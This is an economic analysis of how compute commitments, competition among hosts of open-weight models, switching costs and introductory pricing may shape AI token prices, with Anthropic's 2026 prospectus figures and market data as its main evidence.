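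*Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts the commitments at roughly $800 billion. By 30 June, Anthropic had signed $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet started (Global Data Center Hub, *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion*, 2026). Adding these to the $475 billion of cloud purchases gives a similar total of $796 billion, if no contract is in both groups.

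In November, Anthropic put its purchase and lease commitments at $895.4 billion in the first amendment and $900.9 billion in the second, according to Rijo's *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (2026). EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) mentions a further $150 billion to $175 billion in estimated compute payments not included in these figures, which would bring the total to more than $1 trillion.

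These sums are spread over almost two decades. EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) reports that $70.7 billion falls due in the 12 months after 30 September 2026 and $451.6 billion before the end of 2030. That leaves an average of about $117 billion a year from October 2027 to December 2030. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17 billion, or $68 billion at a yearly rate, so it would have to grow by more than 70% to cover those payments alone. Growth of 47% in a single quarter makes that more attainable, but Anthropic expects its growth to slow.

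### Customers can leave sooner than Anthropic can

Anthropic's customers have committed to spend much less with it than it has committed to spend with its suppliers. About 80% of its revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay for what they use, and many of their contracts let them use less or leave with little or no notice. At the end of June, Anthropic had about $10.8 billion of future revenue under contract, according to Herrera and Kahn. That is just over 1% of its total commitments to suppliers as of a later date.

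In the prospectus, Anthropic writes that to meet its obligations "we must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly". It also warns that it may have to reduce token prices. At the time, it earned more than two dollars of revenue for each dollar it spent on compute, and lower prices would reduce that ratio. So Anthropic lists falling prices as a risk to its ability to pay, whereas people who expect its obligations to force prices up assume that it can choose to charge more.

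The mismatch has already led to discounts. Anthropic offers businesses lower token rates if they sign non-cancellable, multi-year contracts with a minimum spend. It accepts less revenue per token in exchange for customers whose commitments are as binding as its own.

Long commitments can also reduce a host's costs. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic went from an operating profit of $974 million to an operating loss of $567 million. It attributed the change mainly to a $2 billion accounting charge for donations and to $5 billion of compute rented at short notice. Rijo quotes Anthropic as saying that this compute "currently costs significantly more" than similar capacity under multi-year contracts. A host with no commitments would have paid the higher rate for all its compute.

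### OpenAI and the neoclouds

OpenAI's numbers are larger but less firm. In November 2025, its chief executive, Sam Altman, put its commitments at about $1.4 trillion over eight years. In February 2026, CNBC reported that OpenAI was telling investors to expect about $600 billion of spending on compute by 2030. The periods differ, but the gap suggests that the larger number included plans that OpenAI could delay or drop. But OpenAI has also signed very large contracts, including an October 2025 agreement to buy $250 billion of services from Microsoft's cloud. About 45% of Microsoft's promised future cloud revenue comes from OpenAI, according to Quartz.

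Neoclouds also have fixed obligations because they borrow to buy chips. CoreWeave had about $19 billion of debt at the end of September 2025, and its interest bill for that quarter was about 23% of its revenue. In March 2026 it arranged to borrow up to $8.5 billion more. It sells most of its capacity under take-or-pay contracts, but if a host failed to pay, CoreWeave would still owe its lenders.

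### Why a fixed bill does not set the price

A host's obligations determine how much revenue it needs. What it can charge depends on its customers and rivals, and the two amounts need not match. The host's profit is:

Profit = (price − running cost per token) × tokens sold − amount owed

A company with a fixed spending commitment owes the same amount whatever price it charges. The commitment reduces its profit by that amount but doesn't change which price gives the highest profit.

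Suppose that a host owes $100 million a year for enough capacity to serve 100 trillion tokens. To cover that bill, it must charge $1 per million tokens if it sells all the capacity and $2 if it sells half. Rivals charge $0.80. Serving another million tokens on idle chips costs the host $0.10, mostly for electricity. The host now charges $1, sells half its capacity, and is considering raising its price to $2 to cover the bill. The table shows what might happen, using invented but plausible sales figures.

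| Price per million tokens | Tokens sold (trillions) | Earned after running costs | Result after paying $100 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2.00 | 10 | $19 million | −$81 million |
| $1.00 | 50 | $45 million | −$55 million |
| $0.80 | 70 | $49 million | −$51 million |
| $0.75 | 100 | $65 million | −$35 million |

The host loses money at every price, but it loses least at $0.75, which undercuts its rivals. A price of $2 would cover the bill only if customers kept buying 50 trillion tokens, and most have a cheaper option. If the host owed $200 million instead, every result in the last column would be $100 million worse, but $0.75 would still be the best choice.

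Rivals with idle chips might also cut prices. Each would gain from any extra sale above $0.10, so prices could fall far below what any of them needs to pay its bills. Small cloud companies cut chip rents in the same way before October 2025, although many had borrowed to buy their chips.

Such deep cuts are less likely in the real market for two reasons. A host can limit discounts to customers who would otherwise leave, or to work that can wait until chips are idle. A company that develops models can also use spare chips to train new ones. If training is worth $0.50 to the company for every million tokens those chips could have served, it has no reason to sell tokens for $0.40.

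The calculation also changes when the host has no spare capacity, because each new customer then displaces an existing one. The host can raise its price until demand just fills its chips, and it would do this even if it owned the chips and owed nothing.

There is some evidence that real sellers do not always ignore fixed costs when setting prices. In *Does Auctioning of Entry Licences Induce Collusion?* (2006), Theo Offerman and Jan Potters had volunteers compete as sellers in a laboratory market. In some versions, the volunteers had to bid for the right to enter. They had already spent that money when they set their prices, so in theory it should not have affected them. But when several sellers competed, average prices were higher after an auction because the sellers were more likely to settle on a high price together. The fee had no such effect on monopolists. A few hosts with large fixed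 commitments might also settle on high prices, though a single host with idle chips could undercut the rest.

### How commitments could still raise prices

#### Hosts may choose to have little capacity

Spending commitments affect prices most before a host makes them, when it is still deciding how much capacity to buy. In *Quantity Precommitment and Bertrand Competition Yield Cournot Outcomes* (1983), David Kreps and José Scheinkman studied companies that first choose how much capacity to build and then compete on price. Suppose that users buy 10 − P units at price P, as in the earlier demand curve, and that two hosts pay 2 for each unit of capacity, which then costs nothing to run. Each host will buy 2.67 units, and both will sell everything at a price of 4.67. Neither gains by undercutting the other because it has nothing more to sell. If each had bought 10 units, enough for the whole market,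 competition would have driven the price to zero.

In this model, a higher cost of capacity raises the price only if it applies while the hosts are deciding how much to buy. If each unit cost 3 instead of 2, the hosts would buy 2.33 each and the price would be 5.33. But suppose they have each already bought 2.67 units at a cost of 2, and demand then turns out to be weaker, at 6 − P. They will charge between 1.04 and 1.67, and neither will earn enough to pay what it owes.

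Anthropic seems to be cautious in the way the model requires. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said it must arrange capacity years before it knows how much revenue that capacity will bring. EconoTimes reports that the company plans around a low-growth scenario, near the 10th percentile of what it thinks possible. If other hosts do the same, capacity will usually be short and prices will stay well above running costs. However, better software may leave a host with much more capacity than it planned.

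#### A host that needs cash may give up future customers

Judith Chevalier and David Scharfstein explain in *Capital-Market Imperfections and Countercyclical Markups* (1996) why a company in financial trouble might raise its prices. A low price is partly an investment, because it attracts customers who will keep buying later. A company that can't borrow may stop making that investment and charge its existing customers more. Chevalier and Scharfstein found that during recessions, supermarket chains with less access to finance tended to raise their prices relative to other chains.

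A host could do this if its customers need time to switch. Suppose it sells 50 trillion tokens a year at $1 per million and earns $45 million after running costs of $0.10 per million. If it raises the price to $1.40, it might sell 45 trillion tokens this year and earn $58.5 million, but sell only 20 trillion next year and earn $26 million. The host gains $13.5 million now and loses $19 million a year later, which is like borrowing at 41% interest. A host with money in the bank would not raise its price on these terms, but one that would otherwise miss a payment might.

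Quartz argues that AI developers can raise prices because their best users are already locked in. That would make raising prices more tempting, but Anthropic does not need to do so soon. It had $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, nearly twice what it owed for the following year. Its share sale in November raised $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

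Anthropic's suppliers have also agreed to finance some of its bills. Broadcom, which helps design Google's TPUs, will lend Anthropic up to $42 billion to rent chips. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the interest is added to the debt instead of being paid in cash. At 9%, each dollar borrowed would grow to about $1.54 of debt in five years, so the loan reduces the pressure on Anthropic now but increases it later.

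Google has offered up to $20 billion more, and it can delay some of that money if Anthropic misses revenue targets. Zinner notes that Anthropic has beaten such targets before. A revenue target gives a host a reason to keep its prices low. In the table above, the host takes in $50 million at $1 and $75 million at $0.75, before running costs, so if it were worried about its target it would favour the lower price even if serving the extra tokens brought in little profit.

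#### Debt can also make competition harsher

Debt can instead push prices down. In *Oligopoly and Financial Structure* (1986), James Brander and Tracy Lewis consider companies that borrow and then decide how much to produce before they know how strong demand will be. If demand is too weak to cover the debt, shareholders lose their stake but do not have to repay the rest. They therefore care mainly about what happens when demand is strong and high output is profitable. Each indebted company produces more than it would without debt, and the price falls.

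The result depends on how companies compete. In a 1995 comment on the paper, Dean Showalter showed that when companies choose prices instead of output, debt leads them to charge more if they are unsure about demand and less if they are unsure about their costs. Hosts are unsure about both, so theory alone cannot establish whether debt would raise or lower their prices.

Chevalier's study of supermarkets, *Do LBO Supermarkets Charge More?* (1995), is a better guide. It found that after buyouts left supermarket chains with heavy debts, local prices rose where the chain's main rivals were also heavily in debt. Prices fell where the market had a few rivals with little debt, and the indebted chains often left those markets afterwards. AI hosting looks more like the second kind of market, because Google and Microsoft sell access to models and can pay for data centres with profits from their other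 businesses. If an indebted host raised its prices, they could keep theirs low and take its customers.

#### Losses can stop new building

If prices stay below what hosts need to meet their spending commitments, some hosts will fail. That alone does little to raise prices because the chips still work. A cloud company can rent them to someone else, and a lender can sell them for much less than their original price, as happened with fibre-optic networks after 2001. The capacity disappears only when the chips wear out or when their tokens sell for less than the electricity needed to produce them.

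Prices rise when demand catches up with capacity that nobody is expanding. In the example with the $100 million bill, no host will sign a new contract that costs $1 per million tokens while the price is $0.80. If demand keeps growing, the existing chips will reach full use and the price will start to rise. Once it reaches about $1.10, enough to cover the contract and the $0.10 running cost, hosts will start ordering capacity again.

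The price might never get that high. If newer chips have by then cut the cost of capacity to $0.40 per million tokens, companies can profit from building more as soon as the price reaches $0.50. The new capacity will hold the price near $0.50, and hosts with old contracts will keep losing money. Over several years, token prices depend on what new capacity costs and how quickly companies can build it. Hosts' 2026 spending commitments affect those prices only if losses on them discourage lenders and hosts from paying for more capacity.

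### When prices would fall and when they would rise

In late 2026 the big developers did not have idle chips. Anthropic was paying extra for short-term compute because its long contracts did not provide enough. It therefore had little reason to cut prices because of its fixed commitments, and it had enough cash that it had little reason to raise them. The fall in average token prices that Phillips reported for 2026 therefore needs another explanation.

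The commitments will matter more from 2027, when much of the capacity arrives and the payments grow. If demand is strong, hosts will use their chips fully and cover the payments from higher sales. If demand is weaker than expected, Anthropic can first cancel capacity from SpaceX and use more of what remains for training. After that, its best option would be to offer discounts, since it would owe Google, Amazon and Microsoft their minimum payments anyway.

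Higher prices would come later, and only if hosts and cloud companies had responded to the losses by ordering too little capacity. New data centres take years to plan and build, so a shortage could last long enough for users to notice. A host short of cash might raise its prices sooner, but its customers could buy elsewhere unless its rivals were also short of money or capacity.

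## The argument that competition among hosts will keep prices down

Customers can switch hosts most easily when many companies sell the same model, as with popular open-weight models. If existing hosts charge much more than their costs, a newcomer can download the model and undercut them. People who expect low prices to last think newcomers will keep doing this until hosts earn little above cost.

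Hosting an open-weight model is close to selling a commodity such as copper. Every host starts from the same file of parameters and publishes its prices, and a customer may be able to change hosts by editing a line of code. OpenRouter can even choose the host for its customers, sending each request to one of more than 80 hosts based on live measurements of their service (Hanouti, Mustar and colleagues, 2026, *Hugging Face and OpenRouter join forces to make open-weight models easy*).

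### How many hosts compete

Demirer and colleagues combined prices and usage from OpenRouter's public pages with Microsoft's records of what companies used on its Azure cloud. They counted 27 hosts on OpenRouter in November 2024 and 90 by December 2025, including any that had since left. Most of the newcomers sold open-weight models, and some of those models were available from more than 20 hosts.

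But most open-weight models had few hosts. In the month to early December 2025, 137 models had a single host, 32 had two, and 14 had ten or more. The comparison with copper therefore fits only a small group of popular models.

Closed models usually had one seller, and when there were several, the sellers charged almost the same price. A closed model's price also tended to stay at its launch level for as long as the model was on sale. Weighted by use, the chance of a host changing a model's price in a given week was 10.5% for open-weight models and 0.9% for closed ones.

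To compare prices at equal quality, Demirer and colleagues ran a regression on 152 models, measuring quality by each model's score on an index of eight benchmarks. Open-weight models cost about 87% less per input token than closed models with the same score. The estimate ranged from 85% to 91% depending on the other factors they controlled for, and they round it to 90% in the paper's summary.

Three of the four authors published a new version in the *Journal of Economic Perspectives* in 2026. It uses only the OpenRouter data and again finds a discount of about 90%. In *LLMs werden radikal billiger*, asator quotes the new version's three reasons for the fall in the price of a given level of performance. Developers learned to get the same performance from smaller models, better hardware and software made each model cheaper to run, and competition pushed prices down. The first two reduce costs,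 and even a monopolist passes on part of a cost reduction. So the thousandfold fall in the price of 2023's best performance doesn't prove that competition is strong.

### How customers respond to price

In a true commodity market, a host that charged 1% more than its rivals would lose nearly all its customers. Demirer and colleagues measured the actual response as a price elasticity, the percentage by which sales fall when the price rises by 1%. They had 32,539 observations, each covering one host's sales of one open-weight model on one day.

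A simple comparison across models gives an elasticity of 0.55, which is misleading because better models are more expensive and more popular. Comparing hosts that sell the same model raises it to 1.08. The preferred estimate also adjusts for each host's usual sales of a model and for that model's popularity on the day, so it measures whether a host sells more than usual when its price falls relative to its rivals' prices for the same model. This estimate is 1.11, which means a host that cuts its price by 10% sells about 12% more tokens.

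That is a weak response for a commodity. Under the constant-percentage demand described earlier, a host facing an elasticity of 1.11 would maximize profit by charging ten times its marginal cost. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% range of roughly 0.7 to 1.5. Even at 1.5, the most profitable price would be three times marginal cost, and below 1 a host would always gain by charging more.

The estimate probably understates how much customers respond over several months. It relies on day-to-day price changes, and a customer who chose a host in the spring may not notice them until the autumn. Hosts may also raise prices when demand for their service is growing, which makes high prices look less harmful to sales. And a host whose chips are busy can't serve many more customers after cutting its price.

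Other features of OpenRouter could make the response look stronger than it is elsewhere. Its software considers price when it picks a host, so some of the measured response comes from the software rather than from customers. A business that buys directly from one host has no such software. OpenRouter's users are mostly app developers, many at young companies that can change suppliers more easily than a bank can.

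### Prices compared with hardware costs

Prices for the same model vary more than one would expect for a commodity. Ornn reports that in September 2026, OpenRouter listed 18 to 22 hosts for several popular open-weight models, and the most expensive host charged 1.8 to 5.6 times as much for output as the cheapest. Part of the gap reflects differences in service. Demirer and colleagues found that faster hosts charged more, and that 14% of offers were over five times as fast as the slowest offer for the same model. Some hosts also store the parameters with fewer bits or accept only shorter inputs, so customers may not get quite the same product.

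Hosts' costs also differ. Ornn estimated the cost of serving gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, on chips rented at the spot prices of 1 September 2026. The base case accounts for chips being partly idle under live traffic.

| Chip | Cost per million output tokens, fully busy | Cost per million output tokens, base case |
|---|---|---|
| A100 | $0.12 | $0.29 |
| H100 | $0.27 | $0.64 |
| H200 | $0.35 | $0.98 |
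| B200 | $0.15 | $0.47 |

In the base case, the most expensive chip costs 3.4 times as much per token as the cheapest. The choice of chip alone could therefore explain much of the difference in hosts' prices, although the A100 and H100 figures come from different test set-ups.

SnipVote's *Hugging Face and OpenRouter join forces to make open-weight models easy* (2026), a machine-written summary of the two companies' announcement, gives the average price of open-weight models as $0.28 per million input tokens and $1.62 per million output tokens. The output price is 1.7 to 5.6 times Ornn's base-case costs, but this is only a rough guide to hosts' markups. The average covers many models that cost more to run than gpt-oss-120b, which uses just 5.1 billion parameters per token, and hosts also have to pay for staff and sales. On the other hand, hosts also earn money from input tokens, while Ornn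 divides the whole chip cost by output tokens alone.

A customer unhappy with hosts' prices could rent chips and run the model itself, but it would save money only if it kept the chips busy, as the insurer GEICO's *When “Cheaper” LLM Hosting Gets Expensive* explains. For a business with light traffic, the realistic alternative is to switch to another host.

### How open-weight models limit the price of closed ones

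Open-weight models also limit what sellers of closed models can charge. A customer will pay extra for a closed model only if its better answers, plus the trouble saved by not switching, are worth the difference. The highest price the seller can charge that customer is:

Highest closed price = open-weight price + value of better answers + cost of switching

Suppose hosts charge $0.90 per million tokens for an open-weight model, and a customer thinks the closed model's answers are worth $4 more per million. Switching would cost $50,000 in testing and new code, or $1 per million tokens spread over the 50 billion tokens the customer expects to use. The closed model's seller can then charge up to $5.90 per million.

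If competition among hosts halves the open-weight price, the limit falls by only 45 cents, or 8%. If a better open-weight model reduces the value of the closed model's advantage from $4 to $1, the limit falls by half, to $2.90. The price of closed models therefore depends much more on how good open-weight models are than on how hard hosts compete. Large customers are harder to overcharge because they can spread the cost of switching over more tokens.

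Estimates of the price gap between open-weight and closed models depend on what they compare. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compares the best model of each kind and finds a much smaller gap.

| Source | What it compares | Open-weight price as a share of closed price |
|---|---|---|
| Demirer and colleagues | Input tokens at equal benchmark scores, December 2025 | About 13% |
| Ornn | Cost of completing a task with comparable models, September 2026 | About 20% |
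| SnipVote | Average models on OpenRouter, November 2026 | About 25% |
| Mozilla | Best open-weight model and best closed model, September 2026 | 60% |

The best open-weight model in Mozilla's comparison scored three points below the best closed one. Mozilla estimates that open-weight models take about four months to catch up with closed models on long software tasks. In September 2026, closed models could handle tasks that would take a skilled person 8 to 12 hours, while either kind could do shorter ones. So open-weight models limit the price of routine work more tightly than the price of the hardest work. In late 2025, Demirer and colleagues found that customers used the highest-scoring models for programming and the lowest-scoring ones for translation, which cost them an average of $0.17 per million input tokens.

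### Why customers pay more for closed models

Customers often do not switch even when they could do the same work for less. In *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* (2025), which also used OpenRouter data, Frank Nagle and Daniel Yue found that closed models handled about 80% of tokens and that customers kept choosing them even when an open-weight model was cheaper and scored higher. If those customers had switched to the better open-weight model, average prices would have fallen by over 70%. Nagle and Yue estimate that switching could have saved the whole market $24.8 billion in 2025.

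That figure is probably too high because it relies on benchmark scores, which don't fully measure quality. A company may have learned from its own tests that a closed model makes fewer mistakes on its work. Demirer and colleagues suggest this explanation too, along with weaker brands, privacy concerns and less customer support. Some buyers also distrust models from Chinese developers, even though a host in the United States can run one without sending data to China.

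Customers' reactions to new models also suggest that benchmark scores don't measure everything customers care about. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, use of Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell by almost as much as use of the new model rose. Use of the leading models from other developers barely changed.

Azure's records show similar loyalty. In mid-2025, just over half of the companies used a single model in a given month, and for most of the others, one model still accounted for more than 90% of their use. This protects sellers of closed models more than hosts of open-weight ones, because a company can change hosts and keep the same open-weight model but has to buy Gemini from Google.

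### The growing use of open-weight models

Customers were much more willing to switch in 2026. In OpenRouter's data, the open-weight share of tokens rose from about 25% in January 2025 to 45% in August, then fell back to 25% by December. By November 2026 it was 71.7%, according to SnipVote.

Vercel, which hosts web applications, runs a similar service and publishes monthly figures. The table draws on Vercel's *AI Gateway Production Index* (2026) and *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume*. For August, it draws on Vaughan-Nichols's *Open-Weight AI Models Seize Token Lead* (2026).

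| Month in 2026 | Open-weight share of tokens | Open-weight share of spending |
|---|---|---|
| April | 11% | Under 4% |
| June | 29% | Under 4% |
| July | 36% | Nearly 9% |
| August | 56% | 14% |

heise online's *Vercel-Index* (2026) reported in October that the share of tokens had since passed 70%. Such a large shift within six months is further evidence that the daily elasticity of 1.11 understates how much customers respond over time, although improvements in new models may also have contributed.

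Closed models still accounted for 86% of spending in August but only 44% of tokens, so the average closed token cost almost eight times as much as the average open-weight one. Vercel's average price per token rose by almost 20% in May and was flat in June, even though cheap open-weight tokens made up a growing share of the total. The average closed token must therefore have become about 50% more expensive between April and June, despite competition from open-weight models. List prices seldom change, so the most likely reason is that customers moved their simple work to open-weight models and kept closed ones for harder work.

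Large businesses have been slower to switch. In June, only about one in eight of Vercel's enterprise customers ran an open-weight model in a live product, according to Constellation Research's *Open-Weight Models Are Gaining Ground in Enterprise AI* (2026). Blake (2026) reports in *Open-Weight AI Model Use Quadrupled in Enterprises* that the open-weight share of tokens among business customers of Databricks, a data company, rose from 7.3% in July to 30.9% in November. Databricks counts only models that it hosts itself, so the figures leave out any business that buys closed models directly from their developers.

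None of these services represents the whole market. OpenRouter's annual revenue is only about $140 million, according to 虎嗅网's *两个“AI角斗场”加起来卖出1500亿天价，巨头图什么？* (2026). If all of that came from its 5.5% fee, its customers would be spending about $2.5 billion a year, less than 4% of Anthropic's annualized third-quarter revenue.

A lot of open-weight use also takes place outside marketplaces. Lambert (2026), in *How big is the open model economy today?*, warns that all measures of that economy are imprecise, but reports that the host Fireworks serves over 40 trillion tokens a day from models customised for particular customers. All of OpenRouter handled about 30 trillion a day in November. A customised model is less of a commodity because the customer may have to repeat some of the customisation to move it to another host.

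### What competing hosts cannot change

Competition among hosts leaves the chip suppliers' markup in place, as in Spengler's model, and the suppliers even benefit from that competition. In the earlier example, the chip supplier earns 8 when it sells to a single host and 16 when it sells to competing hosts, because lower prices to users let it sell twice as much chip time. Nvidia therefore has good reason to want cheap hosting. It publishes its own open-weight models, and Parekh reports that the company agreed in September 2026 to buy Hugging Face for about $13 billion.

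Hosts of open-weight models have some protection because they can choose among more kinds of chips. Some, such as Cerebras, design their own, and others can use old ones. Ornn estimates that serving gpt-oss-120b on an A100, which Nvidia introduced in 2020, costs less than half as much as serving it on an H100. Nvidia earns nothing when a cloud company rents out an A100 it bought years ago, so these older chips limit what hosts will pay for new ones.

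But few old chips are idle. Customers were renting 74% of the A100s on offer in March 2026 and 90% in September, and the spot rental price rose by 20% over the same period. The A100 also has less memory than an H200 or B200, so it can't replace them for every model.

Competition among hosts is weaker when chips are scarce, because a customer can leave an expensive host only if another has room. An increase in chip rents also affects all hosts that rent at market prices, so customers can't avoid it by switching between them. The growth of open-weight use has therefore moved more tokens into the part of the market most exposed to chip costs.

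The marketplaces that make switching easy are also consolidating. The payments company Stripe agreed to buy OpenRouter for about $8 billion, and Hugging Face replaced its own routing software with OpenRouter's in November. According to 虎嗅网, the biggest uncertainty when large companies buy such platforms is whether the platforms will stay neutral. A marketplace with few rivals could raise its fee or steer requests towards hosts that pay it. But the effect on prices should be limited because customers can still buy directly from hosts.

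### Who will publish the next models

Low prices for open-weight models also depend on developers continuing to publish good ones, and most of the popular ones now come from China. In the week to 22 November 2026, six of the nine most-used models on OpenRouter were Chinese, and they processed 111 trillion of the marketplace's 210 trillion tokens, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter*. In early December, seven of the top ten models in OpenRouter's *LLM Rankings* were Chinese, and one version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash processed more tokens than the other nine together. The only American open-weight model in the top ten was Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra, which was free.

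The competition that keeps these models cheap also makes them less rewarding to publish. A developer spends heavily to train a model, and then twenty hosts can sell it without paying for the training. If they push the price down to the cost of running the model, the developer can't recover its training costs by selling tokens at the same price, so it needs another reason to publish. Nvidia has one, because it sells more chips when people use more AI. A young company may want to become known, or hope that users of its free model will later pay for a better one. These reasons can disappear when a developer has enough customers or its investors want profits.

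American policy could also reduce the supply of open-weight models. Developers can improve a model by training it on the answers of a stronger one, a practice called distillation. OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had evidence that DeepSeek had done this with OpenAI's models. If Chinese developers rely heavily on distillation, stricter controls on access to American models would leave their open-weight models further behind, and sellers of closed models could then charge more. A ban on using Chinese models would affect American customers sooner, because they would lose many of the cheapest options. Mozilla reports that Washington debated a ban in the summer of 2026 and decided against it, and that a major American developer returned to publishing open-weight models around the same time.

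If developers stopped publishing open models, hosts could still sell the ones already available, so prices for translation and other simple work would probably stay low. But within months, competition among hosts would do less to limit the price of harder work. None of the ten most popular models on OpenRouter in December 2025 had existed that February. If closed models kept improving at the same pace, a year without strong new open models would widen the gap between them from four months to sixteen.

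## The argument that today's prices are introductory

The competition that keeps prices down may not last. Some people think hosts are selling cheaply to win customers and will charge more once those customers find it hard to leave or weaker rivals have closed. Ride-hailing companies similarly raised fares after years of discounts. If so, prices could rise even while chips were getting cheaper, and people could easily blame the chip market by mistake.

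Most of these forecasts date from the spring of 2026, when Anthropic was preparing to list its shares and tightening its usage limits. In April, Tangermann quoted Mark Riedl, a professor at Georgia Tech, who wondered whether the era of "close-to-free AI" was ending but thought it too soon to be certain. In May, *AI Prices Are Going Up, Up, Up* predicted that prices would "start to skyrocket" and that businesses might have to pay twice as much for software. In June, Forrester's *Anthropic’s Proposed IPO Will Change The Economics Of Enterprise AI* described AI use as "still partially subsidized" and predicted that investors would not tolerate the subsidy for long.

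### Why a seller might start with a low price

Paul Klemperer explained the logic of introductory prices in *Markets with Consumer Switching Costs* (1987). If customers find it hard or expensive to change suppliers, each customer a seller wins today brings extra profit later, so sellers compete by offering low prices at the start. *Coordination and Lock-In* (2007), a review of the research by Joseph Farrell and Klemperer, calls this pattern "bargains-then-ripoffs".

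Suppose two hosts can each serve a million tokens for $1, and a customer needs a million tokens in each of two periods. Changing hosts between the periods would cost the customer $0.60 in testing and new code. In the second period, the rival offers its tokens at cost, for $1. The customer's existing host can charge almost $1.60 before the customer leaves, so it earns $0.60. Both hosts know this from the start, and they undercut each other until the winner expects no profit overall:

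First-period price = serving cost − expected later profit from the customer

The first price is therefore $0.40. The table ignores interest and shows how the result changes with the assumptions.

| Situation | First-period price | Second-period price |
|---|---|---|
| Switching costs nothing | $1.00 | $1.00 |
| Switching costs $0.60 | $0.40 | $1.60 |
| Switching costs $0.60, but half of customers leave anyway | $0.70 | $1.60 |
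| Switching costs $0.60, and the customer's use triples | $0.40 | $1.20 |

In the second row the price quadruples, but the customer pays $2 in total for two million tokens, which is what they cost to serve. The later markup only makes up for the earlier discount. Farrell and Klemperer think customers usually do worse than this in real markets, because lock-in weakens competition more often than it strengthens it.

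A later price rise also requires that few new sellers enter. If the market lasted for a third period, a newcomer might charge $0.40 in the second period to win customers it could profit from in the third. Switching costs $0.60, so moving to the newcomer would cost the customer $1 in total, and the existing host could charge no more than that.

When prices rise depends on whether a host can tell new customers from old ones. If it can, it will offer new customers a discount while charging established customers more, so its average price need not jump. A host that has to charge everyone the same price will keep it low while new customers make up much of the market, then raise it when growth slows.

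### Whether Anthropic sells below cost

A price is introductory if the host plans to charge more later, even if the price already covers the host's costs. But people who call AI subsidised usually mean that hosts sell it at a loss. Readers can check this for one large host, Anthropic, using its prospectus.

Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.28 billion, and it reported spending $2.4 billion on serving its customers (its cost of revenue). That leaves about 85% of revenue, the margin cited in Palazzolo's *Why Anthropic's 85% Margin Is a Reality Check for Skeptics*. Broader definitions of cost leave much less.

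| Anthropic's costs | Period | Amount | Cost per dollar of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of revenue | First half of 2025 | About $1.0 billion | $0.88 |
| Cost of revenue | First half of 2026 | $2.4 billion | $0.15 |
| All compute and infrastructure | First half of 2026 | $8.9 billion | $0.55 |
| All compute and infrastructure | Third quarter of 2026 | $9.9 billion | $0.58 |
| All operating costs | First half of 2026 | $17.0 billion | $1.04 |
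| All operating costs | Third quarter of 2026 | $17.5 billion | $1.03 |

The 2025 figures follow from growth rates that Herrera and Kahn report. Revenue rose by 1,300% in a year, while the cost of revenue rose by 135%. A subsidy was therefore much more plausible in early 2025, when serving customers cost most of what they paid. By 2026, customers were paying more than all of Anthropic's computing cost, including computing for research.

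Herrera and Kahn also report that Anthropic spent $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure for research in the same half-year. That is more than the total for all purposes in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026), so the two figures can't both be right. The third-quarter and nine-month figures in Sacra's *Anthropic*, a profile by an investment research company, imply the same total as EconoTimes. The $9.7 billion is more likely the whole research budget, including salaries. If the $2.4 billion was all spent on computing, about $6.5 billion of computing spending was left for research and everything else.

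The 85% margin may also leave out some of the cost of reaching customers. *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO* (Strauss and O'Reilly, 2026) reports that more than 40% of Anthropic's revenue comes through the cloud marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. The prospectus does not show how much Anthropic pays each of them, and those payments could be in the cost of revenue or in another line, such as sales.

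Payments to cloud partners also make Anthropic hard to compare with OpenAI. The technology analyst Evans (2026) notes that Anthropic states its annualised revenue before deducting these payments, while OpenAI states its revenue after deducting them. Suppose a customer pays $100 through a cloud company that keeps $20, and serving the customer costs the developer $15. The developer has $65 left either way, but its margin is 65% if it counts the full $100 as revenue and 81% if it counts only $80.

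An average margin can hide products that lose money. Strauss and O'Reilly point out that Anthropic does not publish the number of tokens it serves or its revenue and cost per token. They want AI developers to report these figures, as American oil companies report their output, average price and production cost per barrel. Without these figures, outsiders cannot tell whether one model or type of customer is subsidising another.

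### Outside estimates and OpenAI's accounts

SemiAnalysis published its forecast, *Anthropic 3Q26 Profit Over $1B* (Brookhart, Huang and Patel, 2026), in July, before the prospectus appeared. According to the economist DeLong, who republished part of the analysis, SemiAnalysis estimated that Anthropic's gross margin on inference had risen from about 38% to over 70% within a year, even though Anthropic had cut some list prices. SemiAnalysis attributed the increase to better software and newer chips that produced 17 to 30 times as many tokens per second as an H100.

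The prospectus shows a larger improvement, from about 12% to 85%, but the two sets of figures may not measure the same costs. The profit forecast in the report's title was less accurate, since Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million that quarter. However, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company would have made a profit of about $2.5 billion, or 15% of revenue, without share-based pay and the donation charge.

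OpenAI's finances look much weaker. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* puts OpenAI's 2025 revenue at $13.07 billion and its costs at $34 billion, based on audited accounts that the journalist Ed Zitron obtained and the Financial Times verified. OpenAI spent $2.60 for each dollar it earned. Those costs include research, so the totals do not show whether OpenAI sold tokens for less than it cost to serve them. The accounts are also a year old, and Anthropic's serving costs fell sharply relative to its revenue over the following months.

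### Why losses on research need not lead to higher prices

A host has to pay for research, so it cannot stay in business on prices that cover only the cost of serving tokens. But a fast-growing developer can lose money even when each of its models earns a good return. Suppose a company spends $1 billion training a model. The next year, it sells $3 billion of tokens from that model at a serving cost of $0.5 billion and spends $4 billion training a successor. It reports a loss of $1.5 billion for the year, although the first model has earned $2.5 billion on an investment of $1 billion.

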